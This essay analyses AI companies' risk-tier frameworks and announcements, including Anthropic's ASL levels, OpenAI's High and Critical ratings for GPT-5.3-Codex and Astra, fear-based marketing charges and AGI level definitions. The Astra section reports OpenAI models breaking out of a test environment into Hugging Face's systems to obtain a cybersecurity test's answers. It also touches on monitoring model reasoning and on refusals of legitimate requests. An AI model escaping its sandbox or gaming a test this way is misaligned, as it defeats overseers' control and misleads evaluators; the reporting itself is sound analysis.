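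In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the phrase means setting an example and using "market-like forces" to make others follow it, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has seen the same thing happen with customers and the media.

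This competition for reputation resembles status competition in that an advantage disappears once rivals match it, but here the purpose is for rivals to match it. If Anthropic's strong defences against theft attract better engineers, and OpenAI then builds equally strong defences, Anthropic loses its advantage but both companies' models are safer. Law schools that spent more on marketing to overtake each other produced no comparable benefit for their students.

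As evidence that the race worked, Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies have since built filters like its own against biological weapons. OpenAI's documents partly confirm this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) acknowledged organisations that had published responsible scaling policies, and it encouraged others in the industry to adopt similar approaches. In the 2025 version, OpenAI noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and credited Meta's framework with informing its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

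Anthropic and OpenAI may both have been following METR, rather than one imitating the other. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a non-profit evaluator, with introducing the idea of responsible scaling policies. OpenAI also presented its 2023 framework as one way of meeting voluntary commitments on safety and security that it had made that July, two months before Anthropic published its own framework. Anthropic probably made it harder for a large developer to have no framework, but we can't tell from these documents how much credit it deserves.

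Amodei's recruitment story is about practices, and a tier label is a less reliable thing to compete over. Competing to have ASL-3 protections can make every company safer, but competing to have a model that needs them means competing to build dangerous abilities sooner. The October 2024 definition fits Anthropic's aim better than the 2023 definition because it allows only competition over protections. But a company usually announces strict protections together with the powerful model that needs them, so outsiders can admire either the protections or the model.

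Amodei writes that the race to the top works better when the company setting the example is also the leader, but he acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. By this reasoning, Anthropic has a safety motive for staying in front, and perhaps for being seen there.

Under an appendix to the policy, Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitive position. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the AI research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that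 Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. At least on paper, the policy therefore places more demands on Anthropic when it leads, though Anthropic decides whether it is leading.

### OpenAI's change from four grades to two

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Staff were to record each model's grades on a scorecard before and after safety measures. OpenAI could release a model only if its grades after safety measures were Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if they were High or below. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and expected to refine them.

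In April 2025 OpenAI removed the Low and Medium tiers and stopped grading the risk that remains after safeguards. High and Critical now describe only what a model can do, and staff judge separately whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. This is clearer than the 2023 framework, which used the same four words for a model's abilities before safeguards and for the risk that remained after them.

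It also changed the label a customer might see. Suppose a model has dangerous abilities in biology and OpenAI protects it well. Under the 2023 version, those safeguards would have lowered its rating from High to Medium before release. The model would now be released as High, which sounds more impressive, even if the safeguards were identical.

Between 2023 and 2025, the definition of Critical became easier to meet in cybersecurity, while some definitions in biology became harder to meet. In 2023 a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025 it only had to do so in many well-protected, critical systems, which is close to the description OpenAI gave when it designated Astra. Astra might have qualified under the 2023 text as well, because an alternative test, devising and carrying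 out new kinds of attack from a general instruction, hardly changed. In biology, a model that let anyone create a known biological threat would have been Critical in 2023, but the 2025 definition requires either a highly dangerous new threat or automation of the entire process of making one.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed to the old definition of Critical persuasion, a model able to convince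 almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He accepted that society would have to provide part of the response, but didn't think this let OpenAI "off the hook".

Under another addition, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, establish that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

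### An unfinished rewrite

Under the 2025 framework, if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that tier, which it had not yet done. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, pointed out this gap and said the framework wasn't "much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't stated how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

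In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused some of the work. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the decision to models approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. Constantin reports that OpenAI explained the decision by saying the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building.

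OpenAI appears not to have published the new version yet. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that the company should have structured safety documentation in place before continuing any reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on its most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. Its next long account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, groups precautions by the stage a model has reached, from research to internal use to public release.

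Anthropic and OpenAI are both moving from lists of protections for each tier towards written arguments about each model. These arguments are harder to turn into ranks than a label like "Critical", but they are also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what makes a good argument.

### Why the tiers do not line up

Google's Critical Capability Levels, first published in 2024, resemble OpenAI's thresholds more than Anthropic's levels because they describe abilities. Unlike both, they have no second step. According to Rijo's report on the current edition, Google raised security to "level 2+" for three types of dangerous ability. An AI framework therefore uses a plus sign too, but to grade the protection rather than how advanced the model is.

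| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label describes | Protections in use for existing models | A model's ability in one risk area | A model's ability in one risk area |
| Labels | ASL-2 and ASL-3; nothing defined above | High and Critical | Reached or not reached |
| Harm the company has in mind | Threats to human existence or the stability of global systems | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm along a foreseeable path |
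| What follows | Existing protections continue or improve; further dangers call for an argument | Safeguards before release, or during development at Critical | Risk review and mitigations |

The mismatch remains even when companies measure the same ability. Anthropic sets its threshold for AI research at either a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. OpenAI rates a model High if it is worth as much as a good mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher, and Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If automation tripled the pace of progress, a company could meet Anthropic's test for acceleration but not OpenAI's, which requires five times the pace. OpenAI measures the speedup against 2024,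 while Anthropic measures it against the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI.

There is no conversion table between "ASL-3" and "High", and nobody could write one without changing what at least one of the labels means.

### Legal duties to publish a framework

According to Anthropic, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), New York's RAISE Act, and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act have started to require developers of the most advanced models to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy, whose principles it says helped inform early AI law.

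Because of these duties, even companies with no interest in prestige can be expected to publish frameworks. The duties explain the tiers themselves less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI both had tiers in 2023, before any of these rules applied. Both companies also cover legal compliance in separate documents. Anthropic notes that a law may define "catastrophic risk" differently from its own policy. OpenAI's compliance document uses "systemic" for both what California calls catastrophic risks and what the European Union calls systemic risks. Compulsory publication has not made the tiers comparable, because each company still writes its own thresholds.

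### Correction or relief

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they wrote their first thresholds before anyone had much experience of testing for these dangers, and corrected them as they learned more. Critics such as Mowshowitz suspect that OpenAI is excusing itself from inconvenient duties. Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 rewrite supports a similar suspicion about Anthropic, because one reason it gives is that the higher levels would have been very hard to meet alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had found that the strictest security standard, meant to protect against the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

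The timing of these changes supports the critics. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements just before it had to meet them, and it dropped fixed requirements for later levels as its models approached those levels. OpenAI announced its rewrite within two weeks of saying that Astra might be Critical. But a company also learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, so honest corrections would tend to come at the same time.

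The direction of the changes is more informative, and it is mixed. Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025 that created new duties. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports. In May it greatly lowered the harm required to meet its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, to the scale of COVID-19, but it also raised the level of expertise a model would have to replace. OpenAI responded to Astra by adding expensive monitoring as well as planning a new framework, which suggests that it wasn't only seeking looser requirements.

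Anthropic has also restricted itself in ways its policy doesn't clearly require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. The pause weakens the claim that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid ever having to stop. But it doesn't replace the old commitment, because Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time without breaking a promise.

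Neither explanation relies on prestige, and most of the revisions show little sign of it. Anthropic stopped defining new levels and OpenAI cut its four grades to two, whereas companies seeking impressive labels would probably have added levels and made them easier to reach. The clearest exceptions are in OpenAI's 2025 text, which made Critical easier to reach in cybersecurity and allowed products rated High to go on sale. Both changes have reasonable safety explanations, since a lower threshold brings in safeguards sooner and a separate capability grade is more informative.

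Outsiders can still see a race after a framework drops numbered tiers such as ASL-4. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The article also reports criticism from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, who accuse the company of racing towards AI that can build itself.

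## How AI companies announced that models had reached higher risk tiers

Few people read the frameworks that define the tiers. Most learn from a launch post, a chief executive's message on social media or a headline that a model has reached a tier. The table lists six announcements about five models. Four of the models received a higher tier, and Anthropic restricted the fifth without using a tier.

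| Date | Model | Tier announced | What the company had established | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | It could not rule out that the model needed the protections | Help with weapons, at first only biological ones |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | High, biology | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, and treated it as High as a precaution | Help with biological and chemical threats |
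| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | The model passed three screening tests, which did not prove that it was High | High-risk security work, and automated access at scale |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None | Strong abilities in cybersecurity | All general access |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Possibly Critical, cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
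| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | OpenAI believed that the model met the threshold | The most advanced security features |

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests, failures and safeguards. Reading the card alongside the publicity can show who dropped the uncertainty about a model's risk tier and who added a comparison with rivals.

### ASL-3 and High in biology

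Anthropic planned in advance to use ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision to the launch of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only ASL-2 but had improved on some related tasks. The company therefore decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were needed, and it expected to improve them by running them.

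Test results then strengthened the case for applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. It clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, also new, improved less and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to apply stricter protections without being sure a model needed them, so it could have claimed ASL-3 for both models if it had wanted the label for its own sake.

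ASL-3 also required a lot of work from Anthropic, which counted more than 100 security controls. Some limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, making it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed. Other AI models screened users' questions and Opus 4's answers. Anthropic warned that the screening would use extra computing power and block some legitimate questions, and that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

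This case weakly shows two signs from the checklist. Anthropic called Opus 4 its "first deployment" under ASL-3, but it was comparing the model with its own earlier ones. It also announced the label before determining whether the model required it, though it admitted this in the report's opening summary.

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High risk tier in biology. The next month it released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent met the High threshold, but was treating it as High as a precaution. That December, Axios wrote in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* that the model "did indeed rate 'high'". Axios left out the uncertainty and the safeguards, though it was writing a sentence of background with little room for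 them.

The Axios article was mainly about a new warning from OpenAI, this time that its coming models were likely to reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's models had scored 27 per cent on a set of hacking exercises in August and 76 per cent in November. OpenAI gave Axios the story first, a common way to get prominent coverage, so it evidently wanted people to notice. But Fouad Matin, the OpenAI researcher Axios interviewed, played down one danger, saying that a defended network would catch the long brute-force attacks he was describing "pretty easily". He would have been unlikely to volunteer this if the aim was to frighten people.

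### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "hits"

The label changed most between the technical document and the headlines for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company decided on the model's risk tier. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass all three.

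The tests are easier than real attacks. OpenAI's practice network, for example, has no defenders who might notice an intruder and less clutter than a network that people have used for years. OpenAI therefore called success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. A model that passes them all may still be below the threshold.

Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI gave the model a 30 per cent chance of being High before testing, and that every High model passes the tests, along with half of the models below High. A pass would then raise the chance that the model is High to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46 per cent. The model would still probably be below the threshold, but a 46 per cent chance of a dangerous ability is ample reason to apply the safeguards.

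GPT-5.3-Codex did little better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on two of the tests. The two models performed equally well on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. On the consistency test, which had 34 tasks with three attempts at each, the newer model succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the older one 87 per cent. That is a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts, which chance could easily produce. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2-Codex, it said the model did not reach High but was stronger in cybersecurity than any model the company had released. A buyer who compared only the labels would have overestimated the difference between the two models on these two tests.

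Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. In the system card, published the same day, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". Altman had already announced the label in January, along with upcoming product features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*.

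"Treated as High" meant that OpenAI was being cautious because the model might be that capable, but Altman's "hits High" presented that possibility as a fact. He may simply have been brief, and the difference had no practical effect inside OpenAI, which applied the safeguards either way. OpenAI was not hiding the uncertainty, since its launch post kept the caveat about "definitive evidence". Still, Altman's version was shorter and easier to repeat.

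Altman wrote "our first model", but the full headline of Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its answer to Claude Code* includes the phrase "first AI model with 'high capability' risk for cybersecurity". That wording covers rivals' models too, which OpenAI had not rated and which rivals do not grade on OpenAI's scale. The article correctly limits the claim to OpenAI's releases. It also presents the launch as part of an "AI code war" with Anthropic, and Goldman's article opens with OpenAI pulling ahead in a race. OpenAI encouraged this framing by calling GPT-5.3-Codex "the most capable agentic coding model to date" in the first line of the system card, but that claim is about coding ability and was separate from the tier.

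Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026) went further and treated the tier as an award. It called Altman's post a "milestone" that highlighted the model's "elevated status in cyber defense capabilities". The article thus presented a finding that the model might help attackers as a mark of quality in defence. This is a clear example of reading a tier as a status ranking, but one article on a minor site doesn't show how many readers made the same mistake.

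Within days, safety experts also argued that OpenAI had omitted safeguards that High requires, namely protections against the model acting deceptively or against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework required these only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. In the framework's table, which The Decoder reprinted, this condition appears in the explanation of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards next to it. The critics' reading is therefore more natural, although OpenAI could reasonably say that a safeguard need not apply when the reason for it is absent. If the critics were right, OpenAI publicised the tier without meeting all its requirements, which would make the label poor evidence that the company was being careful.

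### Claude Mythos Preview, restricted without a tier

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public without placing it in a higher risk tier. The model's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to its skill in cybersecurity, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It gave access only to partners that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

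Under its risk-tier policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk from all of them remained low. The tiers did not cover cybersecurity, the ability that worried Anthropic most. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) described "dramatic improvements" and an "unusual move", so a restriction could draw attention to a model's power without any official label.

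On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company presented it as its first "Mythos-class" model for general use. Mythos-class is an unofficial label that grades products by how powerful they are, much as "Level 2++" grades driving systems, and is not a tier in Anthropic's policy. The label carried over the reputation that the restricted model had gained in April. Anthropic also had a practical reason to use it, because customers needed to know that the two products shared one model.

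Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and the company said it beat competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. People who suspect that the warnings were a sales campaign can point out that Anthropic declared a model too risky to release, then sold a version of it at a premium less than three months later. But Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards. The public version automatically passed risky questions to a weaker model, and Anthropic expected this to affect some legitimate scientific and security work.

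### Astra and the critics who wanted a higher tier

In July 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of rating its models' risk too low. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes several experts who thought at least the unreleased model looked Critical. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach didn't meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

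Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought that a plain reading of the definition made the models Critical, but he considered the point debatable. A model can qualify as Critical by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in the Hugging Face breach may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions but promised a technical report after its review. In August it repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

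The status explanation fits this episode poorly, because a company that valued "Critical" as a mark of status could have claimed the tier in July, when outsiders were suggesting it. But OpenAI's restraint in July doesn't prove that it was indifferent to the label in September. The circumstances in July were humiliating, and OpenAI's own framework would have required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Claiming the tier would therefore have come close to admitting that it had broken its own rules. A tier is more attractive when a company can announce new protections along with it.

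On 7 August, thirteen days after Nolan's article, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical tier for a different model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions during training and testing. The announcement is consistent with routine disclosure, because it was quick and carefully worded, but also with publicity, because OpenAI gave the news to one outlet first.

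Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on its own model over cybersecurity. It added that Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier promise to pause training in such cases. By comparing the two, Axios treated caution as a competition between companies. OpenAI's own post does not mention Anthropic.

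When OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, it published more of its evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because a model can learn the answers to a public test during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found and combined previously unknown flaws in both.

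The claim of a "first" again became broader when it was repeated. OpenAI had called Astra the first model "we are designating at this level". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described the designation as "the first time any model has posed such a risk". Only OpenAI's models receive ratings under its framework, so the sentence is defensible if "such a risk" means a Critical rating. But readers could take it to cover rivals' models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had shown strong abilities of a similar kind in April but had not been graded on this scale.

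Axios' headline was about limited access, so readers learned of at least one safeguard along with the tier. In December, Axios had described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. Two days after designating Astra Critical, OpenAI released it with some features withheld. Readers who remembered the December description may have thought the company was breaking its own rules, but it had concluded that its safeguards were now sufficient.

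### The charge of fear-based marketing

People have accused OpenAI of using warnings as advertising since long before it had risk tiers. In 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because of possible misuse, and gave selected news outlets a demonstration. According to Fortune (2025), some critics suspected a publicity stunt and others thought the danger was overblown. OpenAI released the full model months later.

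In April 2026 Altman made the same kind of accusation against Anthropic. Discussing Mythos on the Core Memory podcast (*The Great Reset At OpenAI*), he criticised Anthropic's warnings as fear-based marketing. OpenAI then restricted a cybersecurity model of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited preview for organisations that defend critical infrastructure. The New Claw Times (2026), a small news site, dates the preview to about 8 May. OpenAI had already limited the riskiest uses of GPT-5.3-Codex to vetted professionals in February.

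Altman could consistently object to how Anthropic talked about its model while agreeing that such models need restrictions, so his criticism was not necessarily hypocritical. His own conduct does undermine the stronger claim that restricting access is itself evidence of a marketing trick, because OpenAI's restrictions would then be evidence against OpenAI too. As a direct competitor, he also had a commercial reason to make Anthropic's warnings look insincere.

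Some academics criticise the whole industry. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarises her argument that talk of AI destroying humanity draws attention away from harm the companies are already doing to, for example, workers and the environment. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about catastrophic risk remained concerned about present harms. This is evidence against her argument as it applies to the public, but politicians and journalists might respond differently.

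A Quanta Magazine essay (2026) makes a version of the charge against system cards. It says companies present the cards as though the law required them, like the list of side effects in a drug advertisement, when they actually volunteer the information. The essay argues that an alarming story in a system card may be "the best advertising money can't buy", because writers repeat it and the public marvels at what AI can do. Its example is a famous story from the system card for GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The card left out the prompts and help that people had given the model. By 2026 companies did have some legal duties to disclose risks, so publishing a system card is weaker evidence of a marketing motive than it was when GPT-4 appeared. The omission is more serious, because it made the model look more independent than it was.

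Critics also questioned the evidence for Astra's rating. Two days after OpenAI's first warning, Ali (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private* that key test results remained unpublished. That was a fair objection to OpenAI's August announcement, which described Astra's performance without giving scores.

Bender accuses companies of claiming more power for their models than they can substantiate. Quanta Magazine makes a different accusation, that a warning advertises a model's power, which could be true even if the warning were accurate. Evidence that Astra is dangerous therefore answers only Bender's accusation.

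### What the warnings cost

OpenAI's September designation most directly counters the claim that the Astra warning was empty. The company had raised a possibility, tested it further and published results that supported it. But OpenAI did this testing itself, and outsiders found some of its reporting hard to check. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who noted that Astra's system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations. They were responding to changes in some of Astra's published scores, and said that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get higher numbers, which is "better for their marketing". Their complaint was about benchmark scores in general, not the Critical rating, but it is a reason to want outside testing of both.

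Restrictions also cost the companies business. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Yet it withheld Astra's strongest security features from most potential customers. It also warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

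Hugging Face's experience shows how refusals lose customers. While responding to the attack by OpenAI's models, the company tried to use Anthropic's models, but they refused to help, so it used a freely available Chinese model instead. Anthropic later loosened its safeguards after complaints about such refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the updated Fable and Mythos models interrupt medical and biology questions 85 per cent less often, and that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Anthropic advertised these reductions, which suggests that customers were paying for its models' abilities in spite of the safeguards. That undermines the idea that customers want restrictions for their own sake, but a reputation for dangerous power could still help to sell a product once the restrictions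 become less annoying.

The delay to Astra is harder to interpret. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the release was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company then took extra time over safety. Part of the delay therefore followed from a security failure and would have occurred whatever tier Astra received. The rest came from caution and resembles the costly signal in Spence's model, but imperfectly, because a careless company that had just suffered an embarrassing breach might also have paused.

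A company's warnings about its models can also lead governments to intervene. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, the Trump administration ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Sherwood News links the episode to fears that had grown after Anthropic's warnings about Mythos. But the government cited national security, and Anthropic said officials had described a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, so the warnings were at most part of the cause.

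Altman's record complicates any claim that fear is only a sales technique. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a blog post from 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, in which he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no chatbot to sell at the time. In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He may have believed all this and still have learned that such warnings attract attention, investment and recruits, since sincerity has little bearing on whether a warning works as an advertisement.

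### Why market reactions cannot settle the question

OpenAI and Anthropic were both still preparing their initial public offerings in early September 2026, so neither had a listed share price that could show whether investors valued any prestige a higher tier might bring. Other companies' shares can react, but for other reasons. Sherwood News named Anthropic's launches of Claude Code and Claude Cowork as a key force behind the "massive recent underperformance" of software stocks. Those launches were of products rather than announcements of tiers, and investors were presumably worried that AI would replace the software companies' own products.

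The companies' plans to sell shares also create pressure both for and against announcing an alarming tier. Axios observed that each had to convince investors that it was growing fast while assuring governments that its models were acceptably safe. An alarming tier could help with investors, as evidence of a powerful product, but hurt with governments. On 14 September Fortune (2026) ran the headline "OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount". A longer wait would be surprising if fear reliably attracted capital, though a headline can't establish that the fears caused it.

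Even a listed company's share price would be difficult to interpret. Financial researchers usually study an announcement by estimating an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain. If a share rises by 3 per cent on a day when its usual relationship with the market predicts 1 per cent, the abnormal return is 2 per cent. For a tier announcement, that figure would combine at least three effects:

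abnormal return = news of the model's ability + prestige of the label + expected cost of safeguards and delay

Suppose a share price rises 2 percentage points after a company announces a model's risk tier, and expected costs account for −1. The model's ability might have added 3 points and the tier label nothing, or the ability might have added 1 and the label 2. The share price therefore cannot show whether investors cared about the label. The label's effect is even harder to isolate when an announcement contains other news. GPT-5.3-Codex's tier, coding scores and access limits were all announced on the day of its release. OpenAI's August statement about Astra did not accompany a product release, but it combined a possible tier with new information about the model's strength and a probable delay.

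Researchers would learn more about how a label affects opinions of a model from an announcement that changed only the label. Anthropic kept open the option of withdrawing the ASL-3 label from Claude Opus 4, which would have come close. But the safeguards would have changed too, and customers might have thought better of the model simply because it blocked fewer of their questions.

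## How AGI levels and agent autonomy levels are defined and claimed

Scales of progress towards AGI grade how capable a system is and, unlike risk tiers, don't require anyone to add safeguards. A higher grade is therefore good news for the system's developer, and readers are right to take "higher" to mean "better" on these scales. But a claim to have reached a level is only as informative as the level's definition, and some of the best-known claims about AGI don't rest on any definition that an outsider could check.

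### Performance and generality

Morris and colleagues began their "Levels of AGI" paper by reviewing nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts. One was the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. Another was the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The researchers objected that the Turing test often shows how easy it is to fool people, and that economic value may not capture abilities such as emotional intelligence. They proposed a grid of levels instead of a single threshold for AGI.

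The grid's rows show performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. Its two columns, narrow and general, show generality, or the range of tasks the system can do. In the narrow column, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is at Level 4 and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is at Level 5. In 2023, ChatGPT could attempt almost any written task but did most of them less well than a skilled adult, so it was at Level 1 in the general column, "Emerging AGI".

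The percentiles that separate the levels are measured against adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. To get a general rating of Level 2, or "Competent AGI", a system has to reach at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't make up for weakness at many others. Morris and colleagues thought that the best chatbots of September 2023 already wrote short essays at Level 2 but were still at Level 1 in mathematics and factual accuracy. They suggested that developers publish each model's mix of levels.

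Morris and colleagues didn't specify how many tasks count as "most", though they expected a very high percentage, probably short of 100. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on 92 of a test's 100 tasks but only the 40th on the other eight. It is a Level 4 AGI if "most" means 90 per cent, but it drops to Level 1 if "most" means 95 per cent, because it then fails Levels 2 and 3 as well. Morris and colleagues didn't propose a set of tasks either, so two people could disagree about a system's level without either making a mistake.

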